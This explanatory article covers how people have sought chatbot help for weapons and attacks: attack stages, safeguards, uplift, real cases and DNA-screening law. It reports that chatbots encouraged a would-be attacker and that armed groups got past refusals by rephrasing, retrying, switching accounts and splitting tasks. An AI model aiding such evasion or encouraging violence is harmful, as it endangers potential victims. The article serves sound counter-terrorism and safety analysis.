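# How people try to use AI in weapons attempts, and what detecting them can reveal

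## What is an AI-assisted weapons attempt, and what are its stages?

An AI-assisted weapons attempt is an effort to make, obtain or use a weapon, during which someone asks an AI model for help. The model is usually a large language model, which can answer questions as a chatbot, write software or run tasks on a computer. The term covers both a teenager who plans a school attack with a chatbot's help and an engineering team that has a model write guidance software for a rocket. An attempt counts even if the model refuses, its answer is useless or the plan comes to nothing. The term excludes propaganda and recruitment, the most visible uses of AI by extremists, because they do not help with a particular weapon or attack.

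For several years, most of the evidence came from forecasts and controlled tests, but there are now real cases too. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six operations in China, Russia and Yemen whose operators used its Claude models for weapons software, procurement or intelligence on weapons. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich writes that 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgent group, told her about the group's use of AI in fighting.

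Nobody can yet estimate from these sources how common such attempts are, because each has a weakness. Police often release only part of what they know about a plot. Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Premium Times pointed out in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that Juelich's study has no platform records and documents what former fighters believed AI did for them, not a measured effect.

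### The attack lifecycle

The attack lifecycle is the series of stages an attempt can pass through. It starts with intention, when a person or organisation comes to want violence or a weapon. In planning, they choose a kind of weapon or attack and work out what it would take. In acquisition, they get the goods, materials or services. Building covers making, assembling, programming and testing. They then carry out the attack, and in the aftermath they may try to escape, claim responsibility or study what went wrong.

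Few attempts pass through all six stages. Someone who already owns a firearm doesn't need to build anything. A missile programme can spend years on building and never launch an attack, and a procurement manager who buys parts for a defence ministry may take part only in acquisition. Attempts also return to earlier stages. The team in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours they were asking the model why.

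People seek four things from models along the way.

Instructions explain how to make or operate a weapon, and they matter most in planning and building. With current models, the term must also cover finished code and technical documents, since a weapons engineer may ask the model to produce these rather than explain how to make them.

Covert acquisition means obtaining goods, materials or services while hiding who they are for or how they will be used. A model can do much of the research and correspondence this involves.

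Operational advice is help with carrying out an attack rather than making the weapon, such as advice on tactics, surveillance or avoiding arrest. People look for it while planning and during the attack, and armed groups also look for it afterwards. Juelich's interviewees said they had used AI to study failed attacks, and ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports use from preparation through to review after a mission.

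Encouragement means replies that approve of, strengthen or suggest a violent intention. Unlike the rest, it can occur without the user asking for it. It belongs mainly to the intention stage, but it could also matter later, when someone with a plan begins to waver.

Three of the six stages happen largely in the physical world, which is the main reason to doubt that a chatbot changes much. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI lowers the knowledge barrier to planning an attack, but that planning help alone cannot remove the barriers to getting materials, constructing a device and deploying it undetected. Some of the experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 specialists, say much the same about biological and chemical weapons. Knowledge and physical work overlap, however. Covert purchasing is largely paperwork, which models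 do well, and the same assessment notes that models can now supply some of the practical know-how that people used to pick up only in a laboratory.

Would-be attackers can try to get around safeguards, the measures companies use to prevent harmful use, at any stage rather than in a separate one, because they may be refused help with parts, construction or tactics. They hide their purpose, identity or location, or split a project across conversations so that no single one reveals it.

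| Stage | Help sought from a model | Who has sought it | What a provider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Encouragement | Mainly lone individuals | A grievance or interest in violence that hardens over many conversations |
| Planning | Instructions; operational advice | Lone attackers, armed groups, state-linked programmes | Questions that join a weapon or type of attack to a motive or an occasion; technical proposals with a military customer |
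| Acquisition | Covert acquisition | Mainly state-linked buyers | Ordinary business requests whose stated buyer or purpose does not fit the rest of the account |
| Building | Instructions; finished software or documents; fault-finding | Armed groups, state-linked programmes, some lone attackers | A long technical project in pieces, across sessions or accounts |
| Carrying out | Operational advice | Lone attackers, armed groups | Urgent practical questions, or a sudden silence |
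| Aftermath | Review of failures; advice for next time | Armed groups | Questions about a failure or an attack that match a real event |

The entries in the last column are traces and not proof. Novelists, hobbyists, journalists and scientists leave many of the same ones.

### Other ways to divide an attack

Published schemes divide the process differently, usually because they were designed for another purpose. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) divides it into stages so that experts can grade attack plans one stage at a time. The stages are choosing a type of weapon and a target, acquiring resources, production, turning the product into a usable weapon, deployment, and protecting oneself while evading defences. They also vary by weapon. The radiological version has no separate weaponisation stage,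 and the nuclear version replaces production with moving the material.

This chain has no stage for forming the intention to attack. The researchers gave each participant a character with a life story and a motive, and they also left out escape and messaging after an attack. These choices suit a study of technical plans, but the chain would be a poor description of a case in which a chatbot talked a lonely person into violence, since it has no stage for encouragement.

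The Cyber Kill Chain, an older model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides a cyber intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. It is meant to help defenders, who can stop an intrusion by blocking any one stage. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, objects that such models describe what past attackers did but leave out who future attackers might be and what resources they have.

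### Who makes the attempt, and with what weapon

To fill that gap, Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. The known cases fall roughly into three kinds based on these attributes.

Lone attackers usually have little of what is on the list, and a chatbot may be the only adviser they dare to consult. Armed groups have organisation, combat experience and often weapons. State-linked programmes employ skilled engineers, scientists and buyers, so they mostly want a model to speed up their work. The boundaries between these groups are not always clear. Anthropic judged one team developing software for attack drones to be Russian freelancers rather than a state body, although the team claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not verify.

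The kind of attacker a company has in mind when it tests a model matters, because a study of novices provides little evidence about what a trained team could do. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that some gave a fairly exact profile of the attacker, with education, budget and months of work, while others used only bare words such as "terrorists" or gave no description at all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) usefully distinguishes individuals or small groups with limited resources, who might gain access to known types of chemical or biological weapon, from moderately resourced teams, perhaps with expert backing, who might create new ones.

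Weapons are either conventional or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN). Conventional weapons include firearms, bombs, missiles and armed drones, along with the systems that aim and control them. Gupta and colleagues define the four CBRN types by how they do harm. Chemical weapons poison people, while biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins derived from them, to cause disease, death or contamination. Radiological weapons expose people to radiation without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion.

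AI companies have focused mostly on CBRN weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) criticizes this imbalance, noting that terrorist attacks with explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical one, and that there has never been a radiological or nuclear terrorist attack. The companies are reasoning about the worst case, because a pandemic could kill far more people than any bomb plot. But the criticism has some merit, since two of the four catastrophic risks in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concern chemical and biological weapons and none concerns conventional arms. By September the company had launched classifiers aimed at high-yield explosives and weapons development.

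### Safeguards and their layers

A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use, and companies use several together. Developers can remove dangerous material from the data a model learns from, and they train the model to refuse certain requests. They also use classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or replies and flag or block those in a forbidden category. A request about a weapon may therefore be checked before it reaches the model, refused by the model itself, or blocked when the reply is checked. Access rules cover who may use the service, from which countries, and who gets an exemption for legitimate research.

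Other measures work more slowly. Account-level monitoring assesses a user's activity over time and across sessions. Human investigators follow up on suspicious activity, ban accounts and sometimes make a referral, which is a report to the police or another authority. Single messages can be misleading. For example, Anthropic found the Russian procurement case hard to spot because each request for a quote or a supplier's details looked mundane.

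Security specialists call this stacking "defence-in-depth" and often compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that one layer can stop what another misses. A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Classifiers catch some jailbreaks that get past the model's training, so a jailbreak that works when a researcher tests the model without other safeguards may fail against the full service.

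### Uplift, dual use and open weights

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the AI than with the other sources available to them, such as a search engine, a library or a forum. An alarming reply may provide almost no uplift if the same information is easy to find online, while routine-looking help with code can save an expert months of work.

Gupta and colleagues measure uplift by comparing the plans of people who had a model with the plans of people who had only public tools, so their results concern plans on paper and not weapons. They call help in creating a plan from scratch "generative" uplift and help in improving an existing plan "revisionist" uplift. Anthropic's investigators use the word "uplift" more loosely, to mean how far AI increased an actor's speed, scale and depth. They study real operations and have no comparison group, so they judge uplift rather than measure it.

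Much of the relevant knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it can help or harm. Research on how a virus evades the immune system can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. A request often doesn't reveal the intent behind it, and sometimes even the person typing doesn't know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where thousands of researchers worked on what most of them thought was basic or defensive science. It concludes that users who talk openly about causing harm are often unsophisticated, so a filter that looks for stated malice will tend to catch amateurs.

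Most of these safeguards depend on the developer's control of the model. Developers give up that control when they release an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its weights, the numerical parameters produced by training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from full open source, which would also include the training data and code. The framework, which comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models, also acknowledges the benefits of such models: outside scientists can examine them, hospitals or firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and smaller countries depend less on a few suppliers.

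The drawbacks of releasing a model's files are that users can train away its refusals, the developer cannot see what they do with it, and nobody can recall the files. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models still take substantial computing power and skill to run and modify, which for now favours well-resourced actors. Some of these actors already use both self-hosted models and models hosted by a developer. In one of Anthropic's cases, a China-based defence researcher used Claude alongside a self-hosted model on an internal network, and connected the targeting software to the self-hosted model.

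## Who has used chatbots to prepare attacks, and what did they ask for?

In October 2026, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published an analysis of twelve violent plots whose planners had used AI chatbots. They wanted to compare what generative AI had done for terrorists in practice with what experts had feared. They concentrated on Europe and North America, and looked for cases where people used AI to prepare violence rather than to produce propaganda. At least eleven of the plots date from 2025 or later.

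Twelve cases can illustrate how plotters use chatbots, but they are too few to support percentages, because reclassifying a single plot would move any share by about eight points. Little is also known about some of the cases. ICCT opens with a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that the teenager used AI "in the potential planning of an attack" but have released few other details, so it isn't clear what the teenager asked or whether the answers were useful.

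Another database, by the analysts Broekaert and Webber, gives a better sense of what plotters wanted. It covers plots and attacks in 2025 in which AI helped with operational planning. Small Wars Journal (2025), which republished the work, describes people using AI to learn about subjects from avoiding detection to explosives. Some made pictures of the attack they had in mind. Others refined their tactics in conversation with AI and got answers tailored to their situation, including on how to obtain materials. Most of these uses were for planning, and some were for acquiring materials. The pictures contain little practical information and may work more as a rehearsal.

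### Why the counts differ

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts many more cases. The London-based non-profit's tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". They involve at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. It published those figures on 1 July, almost four months before ICCT's analysis, so newer cases cannot explain the difference.

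Geography explains part of it, because India lies outside the regions that ICCT studied, and one attack there accounts for about a sixth of the deaths in the tracker. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes that attack, a car bomb that killed at least a dozen people in New Delhi in November 2025. According to Tech Against Terrorism, the cell behind it had its own engineer, who researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. The National also links eleven AI tools to the Delhi bombing alone, but in Tech Against Terrorism's announcement eleven is the total for all the cases.

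The definitions differ too. ICCT counts terrorist and extremist plots, while the tracker also covers "mass violence", which needs no political motive. That category can include shootings such as those at Florida State University and at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, which a terrorism dataset might leave out. Compilers must also decide what kind of help counts. The man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 had confided in a chatbot companion that encouraged him but didn't give him instructions, so a list of operational help could reasonably omit him.

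In July 2025, Singapore's Internal Security Department said that nobody had yet proved the use of AI in any terrorist attack plot there. Fang reports this statement in *Why we need to be wary of AI*, along with the case of a 17-year-old whom the department had detained that March. The teenager supported far-right ideologies, had plans for attacks in Singapore and had looked to a chatbot for weapons instructions. A compiler could reasonably count this as an AI-assisted plot, or leave it out until there was proof that the plot had got far enough to include.

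The death toll is even easier to misread than the number of cases. If a bomber asked a chatbot just one question, a tracker may still count everyone killed in the bombing as an AI-linked death. The figure of 70 is the number of people killed in attacks that involved AI. It doesn't estimate how many of them would have lived if the attackers had never used a chatbot.

### Three American attacks

Police and prosecutors have released enough information about three attacks in the United States in the first half of 2025 to show roughly what kind of help each attacker sought from a chatbot and what other resources he had.

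On New Year's Day, Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated Green Beret, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the improvised bomb in the truck went off. Fortune (2025) reported that seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was almost undamaged. Sheriff Kevin McMahill thought Livelsberger had probably planned something worse.

At a press conference the following week, the police said that he had used ChatGPT in his preparations. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he asked about explosives, getting supplies and buying a phone anonymously. Scripps News adds that he also asked about buying a firearm anonymously. He therefore wanted both instructions and help buying things covertly. McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer" and said he knew of no earlier case in the country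 in which ChatGPT had helped someone build such a device. OpenAI replied that the model had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

Both statements can be true. The police had evidence that Livelsberger consulted a chatbot, while OpenAI's reply was about whether he could have learned the same things elsewhere. He probably could have, given search engines and his career in the Special Forces. The bomb also did less damage than the sheriff thought he intended, so the case is poor evidence that ChatGPT made him a capable bomber. The chatbot may have saved him time or spared him from asking another person, which could matter to someone hiding his plans.

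Livelsberger had no criminal history, and Sheriff McMahill said that neither the FBI nor the local police had been aware of him. McMahill also doubted that any agency was able to flag Livelsberger's prompts. The chat history became useful to investigators only after Livelsberger's death, when they could read it alongside a journal of his activities he had kept on his phone.

A chatbot seems to have played a smaller part in the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb there, killing himself, injuring others and destroying the clinic's building. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarises an affidavit filed in the case and mentions AI once, saying that records from an AI chat application show Bartkus researched explosives in January.

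Most of the affidavit concerns another man, Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's extreme view that people should not be born without their consent. Prosecutors charged Park with providing material support to a terrorist. They alleged that he shipped Bartkus large amounts of explosive precursors, paid for more, and spent two weeks at Bartkus's home, where the two ran "experiments" in a garage. The allegations come from a criminal complaint and have not been tested at trial.

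If they are correct, Park gave Bartkus things that a chatbot could not. Park sent the first shipments shortly before he travelled, and his stay gave Bartkus a like-minded companion and some practice. Bartkus did the research three days before Park arrived and almost four months before the bombing. Losing Park would probably have set Bartkus back more than losing the AI, though nobody can test this. Without the AI, he could still have searched the web for information about explosives, but he would have had much less to make them with if Park had not helped.

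The Florida State University shooting left a far longer record of conversations. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others on the campus. State Attorney's Office records reported by News4JAX (2026) show that the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT over more than a year, or roughly thirty a day. Many had no obvious connection with violence, and the topics included personal struggles and relationships.

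Prosecutors listed more than 270 ChatGPT conversations and OpenAI images as exhibits, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim*. On the morning of the shooting, Ikner, the alleged shooter, wrote about his self-worth, not feeling respected and suicide, then asked practical questions about firearms. He also asked about prison, how the media cover mass shootings and what had happened to people who committed them.

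Within the attack lifecycle, only the firearms questions count as requests for operational advice. The questions about publicity and prison would not have helped anyone carry out a shooting, but they are at least as informative about what the writer had in mind, because they concern what happens to an attacker afterwards. The writer also asked them within a few hours after sending messages about despair, and that sequence is more informative than any single message.

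The sequence is much easier to see in hindsight, though, because a reader who works backwards from the shooting knows which of the 13,000 messages to look for. OpenAI told WPTV that it identified the account after learning of the attack in late April 2025 and then passed the information to the police. Florida's attorney general later opened a criminal investigation of the company (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says the chatbot bears no responsibility (Ars Technica, *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting. OpenAI says bot "not responsible"*, 2026).

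### Boko Haram's AI units

Each of these Americans typed his own questions, but an armed group in northeast Nigeria appointed people to question chatbots for the rest of the group, according to former fighters.

Boko Haram's insurgency is in its 17th year and, according to Premium Times, has killed more than 35,000 people. The movement has two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a 93-page study of how both use AI. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, about two each, which gave her some chance to revisit what they had told her. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, she says that people rarely talk about this subject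 and that she could do the research because she had worked on the group for almost a decade.

ISWAP members said they learned about chatbots from foreigners. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, foreign operatives held repeated in-person training sessions between 2023 and 2025. They brought laptops and taught selected commanders how to phrase requests and get past refusals. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, describes dozens of members gathered around a big screen and quotes a former commander who said he saw OpenAI's logo there for the first time. Former JAS members said they were also trained, through different jihadist contacts.

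Both factions then set up specialist AI units behind the front line. The units had five to 20 members, according to ASIS International. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves. They sent questions to a commander or the unit, someone there put them to a model, and the advice came back down the chain of command. The units also trained commanders and managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) explains the limits on access as a way for leaders to keep oversight. The arrangement also lets a unit keep its methods and accounts when a member dies or defects.

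A former ISWAP commander described three main uses to Juelich: learning about weapons and explosives, improving surveillance, and turning ideas for attacks into plans. Other interviewees mentioned identifying captured equipment, maintaining specialised firearms, arming drones, managing logistics and keeping their activities secret. The chatbots they named were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Much of what they described resembles the troubleshooting that any organisation might do. According to ADF Magazine, one former member told Juelich that a chatbot was "like a human robot" because you could type or speak a question and get a detailed answer.

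Boko Haram already had the internet and experienced commanders to learn from. Juelich told the AFP news agency, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that chatbots' step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new. These could plausibly help people with captured equipment they have never seen before, because a chatbot can respond to a fault that a manual's author didn't expect.

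The models sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives or attack plans. Former members regarded this as manageable. Trained users tried again, asked the foreign trainers for help or moved to another account. One interviewee told Juelich that they had received answers on everything they asked about, and added, "We believe it knows everything." This seems to conflict with the refusals other members described. He may have meant that they always got an answer in the end, but the remark also shows how much faith some fighters had in the tools.

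At least once, ISWAP fighters' trust in AI led to deaths in their own ranks. The Nigerian army had dug trenches around its bases to stop motorcycle attacks. ISWAP members had seen riders make long jumps in a film and asked an AI how to do the same. A former member told Juelich that after repeated practice they could jump the trenches in their next attack, and several news reports cite this as an example of what AI taught the group. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight managed the jump. A former commander had praised AI to Juelich because "trial and error can kill you", but in this case the fighters still had to learn by trial and error.

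The best-known success story is also open to doubt. A former fighter recalled an assault in which ISWAP sent 200 men and lost 60. He said AI helped the group learn that a force of 20 sometimes makes more sense. It may have helped, but losing almost a third of his men gives a commander a strong reason to try a smaller force without a chatbot's advice.

Some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the uses of AI they described were all conventional. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that armed groups with close ties to local people hold back partly because they depend on those people for recruits, resources and legitimacy, all of which indiscriminate killing puts at risk. This restraint is probably weaker in Boko Haram than in most groups, given how many people its insurgency has killed.

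### How far to trust the interviews

Juelich acknowledged that she could not corroborate several of the claims because the group is secretive and its active members are hard to reach. Premium Times found nothing in the study about whether the AI companies had confirmed any attempts by the group to use their products. The study also had no platform records, so it relies on what former members believed AI did for them.

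Sincere witnesses could get this wrong in several ways. Only commanders and the AI units normally used the tools, so a fighter who says "AI told us" may be repeating what a superior told him. The foreign trainers are a bigger complication, because they belonged to a network with long experience of weapons and tactics and arrived at about the same time as the chatbots. If ISWAP's bombs or tactics improved after 2023, the trainers could have caused some of the improvement, and the interviews provide no way to separate their effect from that of the chatbots.

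Defectors may also have reasons to distort the truth. They can exaggerate what they know to seem more interesting, or credit a chatbot with a deadly idea to play down their own part in the violence. No source shows that any of Juelich's interviewees did this. The study also includes only people who left the group and agreed to talk, and they may differ from those who stayed.

Published accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal places them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, but Juelich writes in Homeland Security News Wire that she conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026. The earlier dates are those of the events. According to AFP, the study covers the use of AI from 2023 through 2024, and one former militant described use as recent as 2025. These dates matter for judging safeguards because most of the refusals and workarounds involved models that companies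 have since replaced. The companies say their protections have improved a lot since then, and the study didn't test whether the old tactics still work.

The study's account is more credible because members of two rival factions independently described similar units and training. They also told Juelich about failures, including the motorcycle deaths, which people inventing a success story would have had reason to leave out. Both factions assigned people to the work and paid for subscriptions, which they would be unlikely to do unless their leaders believed the tools were useful, though the leaders may have been wrong.

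Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his research on jihadist groups had begun to show. He expects AI to make such groups better at what they already do rather than lead to new types of attack. DW reports that researchers believe an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali used AI to help modify its drones. It also cites two researchers from Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, who watched supporters of extremist groups exchange prompts, share links to chatbot conversations and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. These supporters may be sympathisers who will never attack anyone, so their activity is stronger evidence of interest in the tools than of their use in attacks.

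Company records could settle some of the remaining questions. An AI company can read exactly what a user asked, which a former fighter may not remember or may never have seen. The company rarely learns what happened afterwards, but the fighter knows. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, says interviews like Juelich's are imperfect alone but could be very valuable when combined with what companies and intelligence agencies know.

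### What a chat log can prove

Investigators find chat logs partly because they now look for them. After an attack, they examine the suspect's phone and computer. If they find that the suspect used a chatbot, they are likely to mention it because the public is interested in AI, whereas they would rarely announce that a bomber had used a search engine. Small Wars Journal notes that documented plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly during 2025. Some of that rise is probably due to investigators checking more often, and some to the spread of chatbots into everyday life. With more people using chatbots, more will use them to plan crimes, so the count would rise even if AI made none of the plotters more dangerous.

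Many other cases never enter the count, and listing more known cases will not show how many are missing. Prosecutors may hold evidence back before a trial, and those in the Florida State case were cautious about discussing the chats in public. People who give up on a plan are seldom noticed. Someone who runs a model on their own machine leaves no record with an AI company. Most public knowledge of the AI units in northeast Nigeria comes from one researcher with unusual access.

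The lists also lack a comparison group. To learn whether chatbots make plotters more successful, a researcher would need a record of every known plot in a country over a fixed period, including those that didn't involve AI, with details of what the plotters read, whom they asked and how far they got. Even then the comparison would be difficult, because people who use a chatbot may be younger or more isolated than those who rely on an accomplice, and either difference could affect how a plot ends.

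A chat log can prove what someone asked, when they asked it and what answer they received. It can also be strong evidence of intent, which is why prosecutors want it, but it can't show that the person needed the answer. The Delhi engineer used ChatGPT alongside YouTube, and no public record shows which taught him more. The same answer could make no difference to an attack, save the attacker a few hours, replace a human adviser or make possible something the attacker could never have done alone. None of the cases here establishes that last possibility, and Juelich doesn't claim it for Boko Haram.

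All of these cases also involve conventional weapons. This doesn't prove that nobody has tried to make a biological weapon, since a covert attempt would be less likely to show up in police statements or interviews with insurgents. But it fits a complaint cited in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that speculation about worst cases often shapes claims about AI and terrorism more than demonstrated use does. CSIS itself expects AI's effect on terrorism to build up gradually.

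Jonathan Hall, Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation, made a similar forecast in 2025. According to Computer Weekly, he thought the gains from generative AI "may be incremental rather than dramatic" and would probably matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups. The first prediction has held up well so far, but the second looks doubtful because the most systematic use anyone has described comes from an organised group. Boko Haram could pay for subscriptions, bring in trainers, try again after a refusal and check the advice in the field. A lone attacker usually has nobody to check an answer and only one chance to act on it, whereas ISWAP could lose eighteen riders in training and still use the jump in its next attack.

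## How does AI figure in the covert acquisition of goods and materials?

Someone can decide on and plan an attack in secret, but buying what it needs is harder to do alone. A seller has to agree to the sale, a bank or card company moves the money, a carrier delivers the parcel, and customs officers may inspect it. They all keep records, and some must by law check the buyer or report suspicious orders. The authorities therefore have a better chance of noticing an attempt at this stage than earlier, though the known AI-assisted cases are too few to show how often they do.

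The records don't always help in time. In the Palm Springs case, the precursor shipments that Daniel Park allegedly sent became central to the criminal complaint against him only after the bombing.

Covert buyers want different kinds of help from AI depending on who they are. Matthew Livelsberger, the Las Vegas bomber, had only a few purchases to make and wanted advice on making them anonymously. A defence supplier buys constantly and employs people who know the trade rules, so it mostly wants help with the paperwork. The most detailed public example is the Russian procurement case that Anthropic describes, in which the buyer was trying to get around export controls, one of several checks governments place on sensitive purchases.

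### What the law asks of sellers

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods abroad. Governments publish lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and licensing officials consider the intended use and the end user, meaning the person or body that will finally have the goods. An exporter can need a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows that the item is meant for a prohibited weapons programme. Sanctions go further and ban sales to particular countries, companies or people. The European Union's main dual-use regulation dates from 2021, and the EU's sanctions on Russia ban many sales of dual-use goods. Export controls and sanctions both depend on knowing who the end user is, so covert buyers try to hide it.

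Explosive precursors are chemicals with ordinary uses that can also go into homemade bombs. A 2019 regulation sets the EU's rules on them. According to EU Reporter's *Entry into force of more stringent rules for explosives*, it banned additional substances, required members of the public to get a licence for some others, applied the same rules to online and offline sales, and improved information sharing between companies and national authorities. The European Commission has been working on an update since July 2024. In 2025, Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that follows the proposal, listed it as still in preparation, with a public consultation open until June.

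Synthetic DNA is the newest of these areas and the one where the law is changing fastest. A laboratory sends a supplier a genetic sequence as text and gets the physical molecule in return. Researchers order DNA and RNA this way for work on vaccines, diagnostics and crops, but someone could also order genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare them with known "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and also verify that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the material.

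RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) calls this a critical point of control because it is where a digital design becomes physical material. A language model may help someone design a molecule, but it can't make one. A supplier's check can therefore be useful even if every safeguard on the AI model has failed, which is a large part of its appeal to people worried about AI.

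### Where DNA screening stands in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new national policy on DNA screening, fifteen months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, as well as benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA inside the laboratory. These machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. To be certified, suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

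The policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test the screening systems and the suppliers. Flagged orders will go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against their whole institution. The government is phasing the policy in, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

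The policy works through federal funding, so its coverage is incomplete, and a later administration could revise it. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would give screening a firmer legal basis. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one of them, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding regulations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

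FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for a legal requirement to screen synthetic DNA orders. Leaders of the American companies that manufacture synthetic DNA signed too, which weakens the objection that the AI companies are asking for rules on another industry that would ease the pressure on their own safeguards. The DNA manufacturers have a commercial reason to want a law, since screening costs money and a company that does it voluntarily has to compete with any that don't.

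No law requires screening across the European Economic Area. The European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act on 16 December 2025, and White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* lists mandatory screening, record-keeping and reporting among its provisions. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in April, when the Parliament's research service published *European biotech act* (2026). Britain has official advice for buyers and suppliers, *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering legislation. One option would amend existing laws to require laboratories that make DNA to verify that their customers are legitimate and pass information to the authorities.

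RAND Europe estimated the average annual net benefits, over ten years, of three policies the EU could choose: €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for a condition attached to EU research funding, and €4.6 billion for a law that applies to everyone. On these figures, a law would be worth about four times as much as a funding condition, which is roughly what the United States has just adopted. The benefits rise faster than coverage because near-universal screening deters people as well as detecting them.

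Most of the benefit in these estimates comes from avoiding rare disasters, and nobody knows well how likely those are or how many of them screening would prevent. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation that campaigns for DNA screening, partly funded the study. The costs are easier to estimate, and RAND Europe seems to have set them high. It assumed €100 for the customer checks on each flagged order, while some companies put the cost of a check at about $20. The ranking of the three options is therefore more trustworthy than the amounts estimated for each.

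National laws may also influence suppliers in other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules on access to the US market could spread screening around the world without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Hopkins wrote before the November policy, which gives suppliers that incentive to screen only if they want federally funded customers.

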